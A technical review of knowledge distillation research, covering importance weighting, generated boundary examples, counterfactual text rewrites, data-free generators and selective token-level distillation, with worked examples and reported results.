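Most of the evidence on long training comes from importance weighting, which multiplies an example's loss by how much more common such examples are in the target data than in the training data. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a network to tell cats from dogs, with weights of up to 256 to 1 favouring either class. Early in training, the share of test images the network labelled "dog" rose with the weight on dogs. After 1,000 epochs, or passes through the data, that share had no clear relation to the weights.

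They also compared the labels on individual images. For each of 17 weight settings, they took the majority label from nine runs, and on average 82% of the settings agreed on an image. Runs with the same weights but different random starting points agreed 78% of the time. Majority voting removes some random variation from the first figure, so the two are not strictly comparable, but changing the weights seems to have had no more effect than changing the random starting point.

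The explanation lies in how cross-entropy behaves with ordinary labels. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, it can always reduce the loss further by scaling up its logits. If s is the scale and m is an example's margin before scaling, the loss on that example is roughly e^(−sm). Multiplying it by a weight w gives

w × e^(−sm) = e^(−s(m − (ln w)/s))

Giving an example weight w has the same effect as moving it closer to the boundary by (ln w)/s, where s is the scale. For a weight of 256, this is 0.55 when s = 10 and 0.055 when s = 100. As the scale grows, the weights stop mattering and the boundary depends only on where the training examples lie. For linear models on separable data, the boundary approaches the widest-margin boundary of a support-vector machine.

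Byrd and Lipton's other results mostly fit this explanation. An L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, restored part of the weighting's effect. With such a penalty, the effect of a given weight, such as 4, depends on the size of the penalty. Dropout, which switches off random units during training but does not penalise large parameters, did not restore the effect. Networks with batch normalisation, which rescales the values passed between layers, also kept some of the effect, but Byrd and Lipton could not establish why.

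Removing examples had a more lasting effect than weighting them. When Byrd and Lipton left out part of one class, the networks favoured the other class, and weighting the loss to compensate did not restore the balance. Dropping examples during distillation may therefore have permanent effects that giving them small positive weights does not. The two-line proof does not cover dropped examples, because an example with a weight of zero places no constraint on the student.

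With soft labels, the loss reaches its minimum at a finite logit, so training doesn't drive the logits to grow indefinitely. The weights can still lose their effect, for example when the student is linear and has more parameters than training examples. The gradient from each example is (q − p) times its input, so training can move the parameters only along combinations of the training inputs. If no input is a combination of the others, exactly one such change matches the teacher's logit on every example. All positive weightings that reach an exact fit from the same starting point therefore produce the same student, with the same predictions on new inputs.

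*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022) gives a proof that weighted and unweighted training produce similar results for linear models of this kind and for very wide neural networks. The proof covers weights that change during training, as disagreement weights do. But engineers usually choose a student because it is small, and the interval example is a better guide when a student is too small to fit all its training targets.

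Other replies to Byrd and Lipton explain why the effect of weighting fades, or limit when it does. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, explain it formally using the solutions that gradient descent tends to find. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) points out that the evidence came from losses with exponential tails, such as cross-entropy. If the loss instead fell as 1/(sm), a weight of w would have the same effect as dividing the margin m by w at any scale s, so the effect would not fade.

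In *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, Vo (2025) repeated some of the experiments on a small scale. On two crescent-shaped classes that no straight line can separate, a linear model still favoured the more heavily weighted class after 10,000 epochs, while a small network separated the classes completely under every weighting. On cats and dogs, the effect of weighting had disappeared by about epoch 230.

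In Byrd and Lipton's experiment, the predictions of BERT, a language model, took more than 100 epochs to settle under the most extreme weights. Few practical training runs last that long, and engineers usually fine-tune BERT for only three or four epochs. In a short distillation run, weights can still determine what the student learns first. A fair comparison should therefore include a longer run with uniform weights, which might reach the same result.

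### Sampling with and without a correction

Drawing hard examples more often changes the student's objective unless the correction described earlier cancels the extra emphasis. For an average over N examples, the correction divides each drawn example's loss by N times its sampling probability, P(i). Unequal sampling then affects only the noise in the estimate.

Suppose 90% of messages have a loss of 0.1 and 10% have a loss of 2, for an average of 0.29. The table shows the result of one draw under different sampling rates.

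| Share of draws from hard messages | Corrected average | Corrected variance | Uncorrected average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.29 | 0.72 | 0.20 |
| 10% (uniform) | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| 50% | 0.29 | 0.01 | 1.05 |
| 69% | 0.29 | 0 | 1.41 |

With the correction, drawing half the sample from hard messages cuts the variance by a factor of 27. Sampling in exact proportion to the loss eliminates the variance, but requires knowing every loss in advance. Sampling by a poor score increases the variance. For example, if the student is confidently wrong about the hard messages, sampling by its uncertainty draws them too rarely, as in the 5% row, and the variance more than doubles. The same reasoning applies to training, which needs an estimate of the gradient rather than the loss.

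The correction can also become very large for examples that the method rarely draws. In *MASS*, Liu, Noroozi and Madhow (2026) use corrected sampling to estimate which parts of a written solution most influence a language model. They hide random combinations of parts and divide by each combination's probability. To keep the correction finite, they hide each part with a probability between 0.03 and 0.97. But with ten parts, the rarest combination could have a probability of only 6 in 10 quadrillion, so they also add a penalty to stabilise the estimate.

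Zaheer, Rawat and colleagues (2022), in *Teacher Guided Training*, use sampling without a correction. They generate new training examples where teacher and student disagree, and bound the student's expected disagreement with the teacher on real inputs by the sum of three terms:

average disagreement on the new sample + a term for its variance + the distance between the new and real distributions

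The last term comes from leaving out the correction. Zaheer and colleagues argue that searching for high-loss examples reduces the variance term but tends to increase the average disagreement and can move the sample further from real inputs. They try to limit that distance by searching inside a generative model, which should keep the new images realistic.

In their experiments, nearly all the gain came from having new images with teacher labels, and the search for disagreement added little. On ImageNet-LT, a set of photographs with few examples of many classes, plain distillation reached 47.2% accuracy. Adding images made by random changes inside the generative model raised this to 53.2%, and directing the changes toward disagreement gave 53.3%. On SUN-LT, a similar set of scenes, directing the changes added 0.4 points.

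### Discounting a noisy teacher

Weights can also reduce the noise in the teacher's signal. Liu and colleagues use one language model as both teacher and student, but only the teacher sees a reference solution to the maths problem. To keep the teacher from depending too heavily on the details of one solution, they hide random parts of it in eight ways and use the average of the eight predictions as the target. With only eight random maskings, this average differs by chance from the average over all possible maskings.

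Let g be the gradient on the student's logits that the exact average would give, and ĝ the gradient from the eight predictions. The squared size of the true signal is S = ‖g‖², and the noise is V = E‖ĝ − g‖², where E denotes the expected value. If the method multiplies ĝ by a weight w, the expected squared error is

E‖wĝ − g‖² = (1 − w)²S + w²V

The first term is the cost of shrinking a real correction, and the second is the noise that remains. Setting the derivative to zero gives

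w = S/(S + V)

and reduces the error to SV/(S + V). A weight of 1 would leave an error of V.

The five-message example from the discussion of weight formulas can show the effect if we now treat the teacher's scores as the exact averages. Suppose V is 0.0225 for every message, so the teacher's averaged score is typically off by 0.15. Without weighting, the expected squared error is 0.0225 for each message.

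| Message | Teacher | Student | S | Weight | Error after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, a narrow miss | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.80 | 0.0180 |
| C, a confident miss | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.0219 |
| D, both undecided | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.0004 | 0.02 | 0.0004 |
| E, the teacher is wrong | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.93 | 0.0209 |

The weight rises with disagreement but never exceeds 1. Weighting mainly affects D, where the noise is much larger than the true gap between the models and an unweighted update would be almost random. Doubling the number of predictions would halve V and raise B's weight to 0.89.

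E keeps a weight of 0.93 although the teacher is wrong, because V measures how much the teacher's predictions vary, and a teacher can make the same mistake every time. If a fixed teacher gives only one output per example, V is zero, every weight is 1, and the method reduces to uniform distillation. The formula is therefore useful only when a method can collect several predictions for the same example.

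The formula also minimises the error of a single update, which does not guarantee a better student at the end of training. Over many updates, independent noise tends to average out, but a weight of 0.02 keeps slowing the student's progress on that example.

Liu and colleagues estimate V from the spread of the eight predictions. They then estimate S by subtracting V from the observed squared gap, because noise makes that gap larger on average. They also sometimes raise the weight when the student and a teacher that sees the full solution differ from the average in the same direction.

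The test of this fuller version used a language model with 4 billion parameters and problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. Weighting raised accuracy from 70.83% to 72.22%, or from 72.78% to 73.89% when the method also adapted which parts of the solution to hide. Each score comes from 360 responses, 12 per problem, so the gains are five and four more correct responses, respectively. This is weak evidence for weighting, particularly since responses to the same problem are not independent.

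### A theory that favours clear examples

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reweighting Improves Conditional Risk Bounds*, seem to recommend the opposite of boundary weighting, because they give more weight to examples with a large margin. By "margin", however, they mean how predictable the true label is, and not the distance from a model's boundary:

ω(x) = 2 × P(most likely label given x) − 1

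If 95% of messages with the same features are harmful, their weight is 0.9. If 55% are harmful, it is 0.1. A student can still be undecided about a message with weight 0.9, so an example with a large margin in this sense can lie on the student's boundary.

The theory assumes that each training label is a random draw from these probabilities, that training minimises the number of wrong verdicts, and that the model can represent the best classifier. Under the last assumption, the weights do not change which classifier is best, so any benefit comes from using limited data better. A single label for a message with a 55% probability is close to a coin flip, so giving it less weight removes more noise than information.

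Weighting helps mainly on clear inputs, those with a margin above c. Let P be the share of clear inputs and γ the smallest margin of any input. For a given amount of data, Zhang and colleagues compare upper bounds on the excess error, the error beyond that of the best classifier. On clear inputs, the bound is ε/(γP) for ordinary training and ε/(cP) for weighted training, where ε shrinks as the data grow. With γ = 0.05 and c = 0.5, weighting makes the bound ten times smaller. Over all inputs, both methods have the same bound, ε/γ, unless ambiguous inputs are rare.

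Zhang and colleagues also construct a case in which the methods differ in actual error, which a smaller upper bound alone does not prove. In that case, ordinary training has at least a 10% chance of disagreeing with the best classifier on 1.5% or more of the clear inputs, while the weighted method's error on them can be made as small as desired with enough data. The weights have to come from separate data, and splitting the training set in half to get them doubles the error bound.

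Little of this carries over to distillation with soft labels. A soft label of 0.55 marks the message as ambiguous, so most of the label noise that justified the lower weight is gone. Distillation also minimises KL divergence, which rewards accurate probabilities as well as correct verdicts. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* cites Hidetoshi Shimodaira's proof that, for losses based on likelihood, unweighted training is optimal in large samples if the model can represent the true probabilities. A small student often cannot represent them, and then neither result applies.

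The theory is more relevant when the student is trained only on a sampled label. If a language model would label a message "harmful" 55% of the time and an engineer records one answer, the student is trained on that answer rather than the probability. Giving extra weight to messages near the teacher's boundary would then amplify the noise from sampling.

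## Can boundary examples be generated instead of found in the data?

Sample weights only change how much existing examples count, so they help little if the training set has no examples near the boundary. For example, suppose a teacher's predicted class changes at an input of 4, and the training set has only two inputs, 2 and 8, which the teacher scores 0.02 and 0.98. A student whose logit is linear in the input can match both scores exactly, which puts its boundary at 5. It then classifies every input between 4 and 5 differently from the teacher. Positive weights can't fix this, because the student's loss is already zero. Adding one example at 4, where the teacher's score is 0.5, moves the student's boundary to about 4.1.

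### Boundary supporting samples

Heo and colleagues brought generated boundary examples to distillation in 2018, and believed they were the first to improve distillation by changing the training examples. They altered the pixels of an ordinary training image until the teacher predicted a different class, and called the result a boundary supporting sample.

If b is the image's own class and k is the target class, the search lowers the difference between the teacher's logits for the two classes:

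L(x) = f_b(x) − f_k(x)

L is positive while the teacher prefers b, zero where the two classes tie, and negative once the teacher prefers k. Each step changes the image according to

xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ − η(L(xᵢ) + ε) × ∇L(xᵢ)/‖∇L(xᵢ)‖

The final fraction is the direction in which L rises fastest, scaled to length 1. The step length is therefore η(L + ε), so steps are longer far from the boundary and shorter close to it. Heo and colleagues set η to 0.3. The small constant ε pushes the image across the boundary. Suppose L starts at 4 and changes by 1 for each unit of distance. Without ε, each step reduces L by 30%, so L is still 0.11 after ten steps and the image never crosses. With ε = 0.5, it crosses on the seventh step, at L = −0.13.

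The search succeeds when L changes from positive to negative. Heo and colleagues discard the image if a third class scores higher than both b and k, or if the image has not crossed the boundary after ten steps.

They draw the target class at random, using the teacher's probabilities p:

P(k) = p_k / (1 − p_b)

If the teacher gives a photograph 0.90 for "cat", 0.07 for "dog" and 0.03 for everything else, the search targets "dog" 70% of the time. This favours boundaries between classes that the teacher is more likely to confuse. With only two classes, there is one possible target.

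Heo and colleagues select up to 64 starting images from each batch of 256. The teacher and student must both classify an image correctly, and images with the largest squared difference ‖p − q‖² between the two models' probabilities are preferred. Disagreement between the models therefore affects where the search starts, but the search uses only the teacher.

The student trains on the original images as in ordinary distillation, and a third loss term makes it match the teacher's soft labels on the generated images. The multiplier on this term starts at 2 and falls to zero three quarters of the way through training. Accuracy was lower when the term stayed active until the end.

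### What the generated images add

The main test used CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and a 26-layer teacher with 92.55% accuracy. The number in each student's name is its layer count.

| Student | True labels only | Plain distillation | With boundary samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-8 | 86.02% | 86.66% | 87.32% |
| ResNet-14 | 89.11% | 89.75% | 90.34% |
| ResNet-20 | 90.16% | 90.77% | 91.23% |

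The boundary samples added between 0.46 and 0.66 points, close to what plain distillation added to training on true labels. Each figure is an average of ten runs, reported without a measure of spread. On ImageNet images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, the gain was only 0.26 points. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, the gain was 0.64 points, but two methods that copy the teacher's internal layers did better.

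Heo and colleagues also tested whether any extra images would work as well. With ResNet-8 as the student, adding random noise to the starting images instead of searching for the boundary gave 86.73% accuracy, a gain of only 0.07 points. Other attack methods gave between 86.94% and 87.06%, and the boundary search gave 87.32%. This is good evidence that the direction of the change matters, although the differences between the attacks are small.

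Choosing the starting images at random instead of by the selection rule also reduced accuracy, to 87.10%, but kept about two thirds of the total gain. Random choice drops both the requirement that the two models be correct and the preference for disagreement, so the test can't show which of them helped.

Heo and colleagues cut the student's training set in stages to 20% of its full size, while keeping a teacher trained on all of it. As the set shrank, the advantage of boundary samples over training on true labels grew, while the advantage of other distillation methods stayed roughly the same. This fits the idea that generated examples help most when a small training set leaves gaps around the boundary.

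To check whether the student's boundary had moved closer to the teacher's, they ran the search on both models from the same image toward the same class, then compared the two resulting changes to the image. Magnitude similarity is the length of the shorter change divided by that of the longer one. Angle similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two changes. If the teacher's prediction flips after a change of length 2 and the student's after a change of length 1.5, the magnitude similarity is 0.75, even if the changes point in different directions.

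Plain distillation mainly raised magnitude similarity, while adding boundary samples raised both magnitude and angle similarity. But angle similarity stayed at roughly 0.2 to 0.25, where 1 would mean identical directions, so the teacher's and student's boundaries still differed a lot. The comparison may also favour the method, because it uses the same kind of search that made the training images.

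Heo and colleagues reported accuracy only on unaltered images, so their results don't show that the student resists attacks. Their teacher wasn't trained to resist attacks either, and a student could copy its boundary closely and be just as easy to fool. *A Comprehensive Survey on Knowledge Distillation* (2025) treats distillation for robustness as a separate branch and notes that ordinary distillation does not guarantee robustness.

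### Rewriting text across the boundary

Small numerical changes do not work directly on text because most of them do not correspond to any sequence of words. *Few-Shot Knowledge Distillation of LLMs With Counterfactual Explanations* (Hamman, Dissanayake and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the language model GPT-4o to rewrite each training text with as few changes as possible so that its label flips. For example, "I loved the movie" might become "I hated the movie". The method then checks that the rewrite, called a counterfactual, also flips the teacher's prediction. The student trains on each original and its counterfactual in the same batch.

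The comparison gives both students the same number of examples. One gets only original texts, while the other gets half as many originals plus a counterfactual for each. The table shows how many points of accuracy the counterfactuals added to plain distillation for a student with 44 million parameters.

| Dataset | 8 examples | 64 examples | 512 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | +8.7 | +2.3 | +1.4 |
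| CoLA (grammatical or not) | +4.6 | +2.2 | +2.0 |
| IMDB film reviews | +12.1 | +0.3 | −0.4 |
| SST2 film review excerpts | +10.2 | +0.7 | −0.7 |
| Yelp reviews | +2.6 | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| Sentiment140 tweets | +4.9 | +6.4 | −1.8 |
| Average | +7.2 | +1.9 | 0.0 |

The individual gains at eight examples are uncertain, because accuracy varied by several points between the five runs. But all six gains are positive, and the average gain falls to zero as the amount of data grows, much as in Heo's experiment. Even at 512 examples, the student with counterfactuals did about as well as the student without them, using half as many original texts.

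Hamman and colleagues offer two explanations. The first uses Fisher information, which measures how precisely data can determine a model's parameters. In logistic regression, an example x with teacher probability p contributes

p(1 − p) x xᵀ

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at the boundary and 0.02 at p = 0.98, so an example at the boundary can be about 13 times as informative as one at p = 0.98. This is a reason to collect examples near the boundary rather than to weight them more heavily, since the formula already assumes equal weights for all examples.

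However, the proof makes two assumptions that conflict if the teacher is confident about the ordinary texts. It assumes that counterfactuals have logits close to zero, and that the average of x xᵀ is about the same for counterfactuals and ordinary texts. But that average determines the mean squared logit, so the second assumption implies that both groups have a similar mean squared logit. Examples exactly on the boundary show where it lies but not how steeply the teacher's probability rises away from it, so the originals are needed too. The movie example also doesn't fit the assumption of near-zero logits, because a teacher would probably be confident that "I hated the movie" is negative.

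The second explanation is geometric and holds even if the counterfactual is not exactly on the boundary. The teacher assigns opposite labels to a text and its counterfactual, so its boundary must cross the line segment between them. If the student assigns the same labels as the teacher to both texts, its boundary crosses the same segment, and the two crossing points are no further apart than the two texts. Let α be the largest distance between any text and its counterfactual, and suppose that every point on either boundary is within ε of one of that model's crossing points. Then every point on each boundary is within α + ε of the other boundary.

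A small α is realistic because the rewrites are minimal, but a small ε is much harder, since four pairs cannot cover a boundary in a space with thousands of dimensions. The argument explains why a pair constrains the student locally, but with so little data it gives no useful guarantee for the student as a whole.

When Hamman and colleagues removed the teacher's soft labels from the loss, the counterfactuals still helped, but much less. They do not report testing GPT-4o rewrites that leave the teacher's prediction unchanged, so some of the gain might come from new wording from a much stronger language model rather than from crossing the boundary.

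Kehelella and Dutta (2026), in *COFFEQA*, extend the method to answering questions about a passage. They use a language model to edit the passage so that it supports a different answer, for instance by changing the date a bridge opened. They keep the edit if the teacher gives the new answer and the edited passage makes that answer much more likely than the question alone does.

With the same number of examples, counterfactuals raised the average F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, from 66.42 to 69.27 for T5 models and from 66.21 to 67.72 for Qwen2.5 models. But the baseline used only the examples with the smallest teacher margins, and Kehelella and Dutta had found that students learn less well from these examples when data are scarce. The result shows that counterfactuals can make low-margin examples more useful, but not that they beat a random selection of ordinary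 examples.

### Generators that look for disagreement

Sometimes engineers have a trained teacher but no access to its training data, for example because the data are private. One solution is to train a generator, a network that turns random numbers into images, alongside the student:

min over student, max over generator: E[KL(p(x̂)‖q(x̂))]

Here x̂ is a generated image, and p and q are the teacher's and student's outputs on it. Training alternates between updating the generator to increase the disagreement between p and q and updating the student to reduce it. This is an extreme form of disagreement weighting, because it fills the training set with examples made to produce disagreement instead of giving such examples extra weight.

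Nothing in this objective keeps the images realistic. The models may disagree most about meaningless patterns that no user would ever submit, and a small student could then waste capacity on copying the teacher's answers to them. Fang, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Model Inversion for Data-Free Knowledge Distillation*, warn that examples with large disagreement may simply be outliers. Their method counts disagreement only when both models predict the same class:

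reward = KL(p‖q) if the top classes match, and 0 otherwise

They argue that this moves images toward the decision boundary. With two classes, the reward is large only when one model is confident and the other is almost undecided. The reward is 0.62 if the teacher's score is 0.99 and the student's is 0.51, but 1.57 if the scores are swapped. The rule therefore favours images near the teacher's boundary on which the student is too confident. The reward grows without limit as the student becomes more confident, so the rule cannot exclude outliers by itself.

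The restriction also ignores cases where the student contradicts the teacher. Of the five messages used earlier to compare weights, B, C and E would get no reward, though B and C are the two that the student misses and the teacher catches.

Fang and colleagues used other loss terms to make the images more realistic. One matches the averages and variances that the teacher's batch-normalisation layers stored during its training. Another makes each new image easy to distinguish from earlier ones, because generators tend to produce near-copies. They then removed parts of the method one at a time.

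| Version | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 90.01% | 57.91% |
| Without the disagreement term | 87.71% | 56.88% |
| Without the diversity term | 85.97% | 56.41% |
| Without the generator (pixels changed directly) | 83.65% | 54.15% |

The disagreement term added 2.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.0 on CIFAR-100. These gains are larger than those Zaheer and colleagues got by directing image changes toward disagreement, perhaps because they also had real images to train on. Diversity mattered more than disagreement on both datasets. The experiment supports looking for disagreement, but Fang and colleagues did not test whether the same-class rule works better than unrestricted disagreement.

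The same student did better when it trained on the original labelled images, reaching 91.12% on CIFAR-10 and 65.31% on CIFAR-100. *Improving Diversity in Black-box Few-shot Knowledge Distillation* (2026) argues that engineers rarely need to compress a model without any data, because they usually have some images for checking the result. Its few-shot method used only a small share of the real data and clearly outperformed data-free methods.

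Newer methods differ in how they use the boundary. *Conditional Pseudo-Supervised Contrast for Data-Free Knowledge Distillation* (2025) gives the generator a class label for each image. It keeps the same contest between generator and student, but its formula has no same-class restriction. *ZOPGA-KD* (2026) uses no generator and needs only the teacher's logits. It also describes an earlier method that moves random noise away from the teacher's boundaries. This makes some sense when starting from noise, since an image near a boundary may resemble neither class.

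Boundary search can also fail when a model makes many linked decisions at once. *On the Failure of Boundary-Seeking Distillation in Bottlenecked Generative Architectures* (Kina, 2026) applies it to autoencoders, which compress an image into a few numbers and then rebuild it, and treats each part of the rebuilt image as a separate classification. All the parts depend on the same few numbers, so moving each one toward its own boundary produced conflicting gradients. Keeping the generated inputs close to the patterns the autoencoder had learned avoided the conflict.

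### Moving images toward uncertainty

*DEED*, a 2026 method, moves real images toward inputs where the teacher is uncertain or disagrees with the student. The teacher is an ensemble, a group of networks whose probabilities are averaged. Its uncertainty U is the entropy of that average, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The change to each image is

δ = ε × Uᵃ × sign(∇ₓφ(x))

where ε is 4/255 of the pixel range and a is between 1 and 1.5. Early in training, φ is the teacher's entropy, and it can later become the KL divergence from teacher to student. With a = 1, an image with U = 0.9 can change by 3.6/255 per pixel, and one with U = 0.2 by only 0.8/255. Images that are already ambiguous therefore move furthest.

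The description of the entropy step appears to contain an error. It treats the teacher's output as a constant when calculating the gradient, which makes the gradient of the entropy zero, so the image would not change. A working version has to calculate how the teacher's output changes with the image, while keeping the teacher's parameters fixed.

*DEED* also uses the altered images differently from Heo and colleagues. A consistency loss trains the student to give similar outputs for an image before and after the change, rather than to copy the teacher's soft label on the altered image. This loss gives more weight to images about which the teacher is certain. A separate loss makes the student less confident on images about which the teacher is uncertain.

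*DEED* uses a second set of altered images, together with images from other datasets, as examples of unfamiliar input. The student learns to give them a high "energy", a score that is high when all the logits are low. A slightly altered photograph of a cat can therefore count as unfamiliar, whereas Heo and colleagues would use it to teach the student the boundary between "cat" and "dog". This suits *DEED*'s aims of producing well-calibrated probabilities and detecting unfamiliar images, but it makes the paper weaker evidence about copying a teacher's boundary.

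In *DEED*'s supplementary ablations on CIFAR-100, removing the consistency loss lowered accuracy from 79.79% to 79.58%. It also lowered the chance that a random unfamiliar image scored as more unfamiliar than a random ordinary one, from 88.95% to 87.32%. This is the closest the ablations come to isolating the effect of the altered images. They remove whole loss terms, and none replaces the directed changes with random noise of the same size, as Heo and colleagues did in their control.

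## Does selective distillation beat uniform distillation on ordinary tests?

Selective distillation beats uniform distillation by a fraction of a point in some tests on unaltered inputs and loses in others. Its clearer benefit is shorter training, though a random selection of the same size would provide most of the same reduction in training time.

A student trained on a chosen fifth of the data differs from a uniformly trained one in both how much data it sees and which data it sees. Separating the two effects requires a third student trained on a random fifth. If the student trained on the chosen fifth does better than the one trained on the random fifth, the selection helped. If both do about as well as the uniformly trained student, most of the data was redundant.

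### Choosing positions in a text

In February 2026, Tavor and colleagues published a comparison of nine selection signals that included this control. The teacher was Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, and the student was the smaller Qwen3-1.7B. The student trained for one pass over 80 million tokens of educational web text, with KL divergence at temperature 1 as its only loss.

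The researchers varied one choice at a time. To compare signals, for example, they always kept the top 20% of positions in each text and changed only the score used to rank them. They ran each version with three random seeds. They set the temperature and similar settings once for all methods, without retuning them for selective distillation, so the selective methods had no tuning advantage. The loss is an average over the positions kept, so when 20% are kept, each counts five times as much as under full distillation. The number of training updates stays the same.

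The main score is the average accuracy on five tests: three of multiple-choice reasoning, one of school mathematics (GSM8K) and one of predicting a word from a long passage (LAMBADA). The student scored 61.9 before distillation, and the teacher scored 73.8. Perplexity in the table measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Positions used for distillation | Accuracy | Standard deviation | Perplexity |
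|---|---|---|---|
| All (full distillation) | 64.4 | 0.20 | 7.3 |
| Random 20% | 64.2 | 0.15 | 7.7 |
| Top 20% by student entropy plus KL | 65.1 | 0.13 | 6.8 |
| by student entropy | 64.8 | 0.14 | 6.9 |
| by reverse KL | 64.7 | 0.10 | 6.8 |
| by loss ratio | 64.6 | 0.02 | 6.5 |
| by loss ratio plus student entropy | 64.6 | 0.06 | 6.7 |
| by KL | 64.5 | 0.16 | 7.2 |
| by the student's loss on the true token | 63.8 | 0.16 | 8.1 |
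| by the teacher's loss on the true token | 63.4 | 0.30 | 9.3 |
| by teacher entropy | 63.2 | 0.68 | 9.4 |

Distilling at all matters much more than choosing which positions to distill. Full distillation added 2.5 points to the student's accuracy, and distilling on a random fifth of the positions added 2.3. In a separate test on validation questions, distilling on about 1% of positions, chosen by student entropy or reverse KL, matched full distillation. With only 0.25%, the student changed little.

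Student entropy beat full distillation by 0.4 points. With three runs each, the standard error of that difference is

√((0.20² + 0.14²)/3) ≈ 0.14

so the gap is nearly three standard errors. For samples this small, that is close to the usual 5% cut-off for statistical significance. The 0.6-point gap between student entropy and random selection is about five standard errors, which is better evidence that the choice of positions matters. These figures cover only the variation between training runs, and a different set of test questions could also shift the gaps.

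Entropy plus KL has the best test score, 0.7 points above full distillation. But Tavor and colleagues had chosen student entropy as their main signal using the validation questions, where entropy plus KL scored no higher. Three of the nine signals tied for first on those questions, and of the three, only student entropy did not need the teacher's output. The highest of nine test scores is probably due in part to luck, so 0.4 points is a safer estimate of the gain than 0.7.

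KL selection, the simplest form of selection by disagreement, beat full distillation by only 0.1 points, less than one standard error, and random selection by 0.3 points. The choice of disagreement measure seems to matter little, both here and for images. When *What to Distill* kept half of the CIFAR-100 training samples, ranking them by KL, Jensen-Shannon divergence or cross-entropy gave accuracies that differed by 0.1 to 0.6 points, depending on which of three students was trained.

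Three signals did worse than random selection. Two of them, teacher entropy and the teacher's loss, favour positions where the teacher predicts the next token poorly, so its output there may teach the student little. *Distilling What Matters* (Sengupta, Seth and Chakraborty, 2026) found that distillation gave a median improvement of 4% where the teacher was confident and 0.5% where it was uncertain. The third signal, the student's loss on the true token, is high at any unexpected token, even one that no model could have predicted. The loss ratio divides the student's loss by the teacher's, which ranks such tokens lower and may explain why it scored 0.8 points higher than the student's loss alone.

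### Selection rules and continuous weights

All these results use weights of one or zero. Tavor and colleagues did not train a student with continuous entropy weights, but one of their sampling rules, which draws positions in proportion to student entropy, has the same expected loss. This rule scored 63.0, well below random selection, whereas the top-20% rule scored 64.8 with the same signal.

Part of the loss probably comes from sampling noise. Accuracy was 63.6 with the correction that restores the objective of full distillation and 64.4 with full distillation, so noise seems to lower accuracy by about 0.8 points. Entropy weighting may account for the remaining 0.6 points, but the two sampling rules do not have the same amount of noise, so the experiment cannot confirm this.

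Two other rules came closer to the top-20% rule. A single entropy threshold for all batches scored 64.5, and a curriculum from low to high entropy scored 64.6. On the validation questions, both had beaten the top-20% rule, by 0.2 and 0.1 points. The ranking reversed between the two sets of questions, so it is not a good reason to choose one rule over another.

AT-KD, the only established weighting method in the comparison, scored 63.8. It splits positions into easy and hard groups by the probability the teacher gives the true token, and uses a different loss for each group. Because it relies on the teacher's uncertainty, which was also a poor basis for selection, its score provides little evidence about weights that depend on the student.

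### Instruction following and calibration

Selection mostly did better on the other measures, though by uneven amounts. Tavor and colleagues also tested how often the student followed explicit formatting instructions. Full distillation scored 20.5 and student entropy 21.4, but the standard deviations were 0.56 and 0.81, so that gap could easily be chance. The loss ratio scored 22.5, with a standard deviation of 0.12, and had the lowest perplexity.

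Student-entropy selection gave slightly worse calibration than full distillation. The usual measure is expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. It was 30.5% for the undistilled student, 27.3% after full distillation and 27.6% after entropy selection, an increase larger than the variation between runs. KL selection reduced the error to 26.7%. An operator who sets a filter's threshold from the relative harm of misses and false alarms needs risk scores that are accurate probabilities, so a slightly less accurate method could be preferable if it is better calibrated.

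### How far the results carry over to classifiers

A position in a text is only partly like a message sent to a filter. Each is a separate classification, but a classifier that skips a message in training learns nothing from it. When the loss skips most positions in a text, the student still takes the whole text as input, and each prediction at a kept position also trains the parameters that process the words before it.

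A soft label over a whole vocabulary also carries far more information than the single probability from a two-class filter, so training on a fifth of the labels may lose less than it would with a filter. The five tests measure average ability, so they cannot show whether selection improved the student in a region where it was weak, which is the usual reason for weighting a classifier's training data toward its boundary.

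### Choosing whole texts

Choosing whole texts is closer to choosing messages for a classifier, since the student never sees the texts left out. To test this kind of selection, Tavor and colleagues averaged the untrained student's entropy over each text, kept the 20% of texts with the highest averages, and distilled on every position in them.

Selective distillation scored 64.2, compared with 64.0 for distillation on a random 20% of texts. The standard deviations were 0.58 and 0.27, so the 0.2-point difference is about half a standard error. Both scores were below the 64.4 of full distillation. Training on a fifth of the texts also meant roughly 2,000 updates instead of 10,000, so the shorter run may explain part of the shortfall against full distillation.

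The choice of signal made no visible difference to accuracy. In single runs, selecting texts by student entropy, KL and the loss ratio gave 64.2, 64.2 and 64.3. Yet entropy and the loss ratio selected largely different texts. If such different selections produce equally good students, selecting by these signals probably doesn't yield an especially valuable set of texts.

One reason may be that averaging hides useful variation within a text. Many positions in a text with high average entropy are still easy for the student, and a text with a low average can have a few hard ones. When Tavor and colleagues combined both kinds of selection, keeping the top 20% of positions within the top 20% of texts, accuracy rose to 64.6 with 4% of the original positions. They did not compare this with random positions from random texts, so the contribution of each choice is unclear.

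### Training on mathematics problems

Position selection did worse when the training data covered a single task. Tavor and colleagues repeated the experiment with GSM8K's training problems and tested the student on new problems from the same set. In one version, the student trained on the dataset's fixed solutions. In the other, it trained on solutions it wrote itself, with reverse KL as the loss. The student's accuracy before distillation was 68.2%.

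| Data used for distillation | Fixed solutions | Student's own solutions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 71.6% | 70.6% |
| Random 20% of positions | 70.2% | 69.3% |
| Top 20% of positions by student entropy | 69.5% | 70.0% |
| Top 20% of samples by student entropy | 69.0% | 70.4% |
| Both entropy selections | 70.9% | 71.2% |

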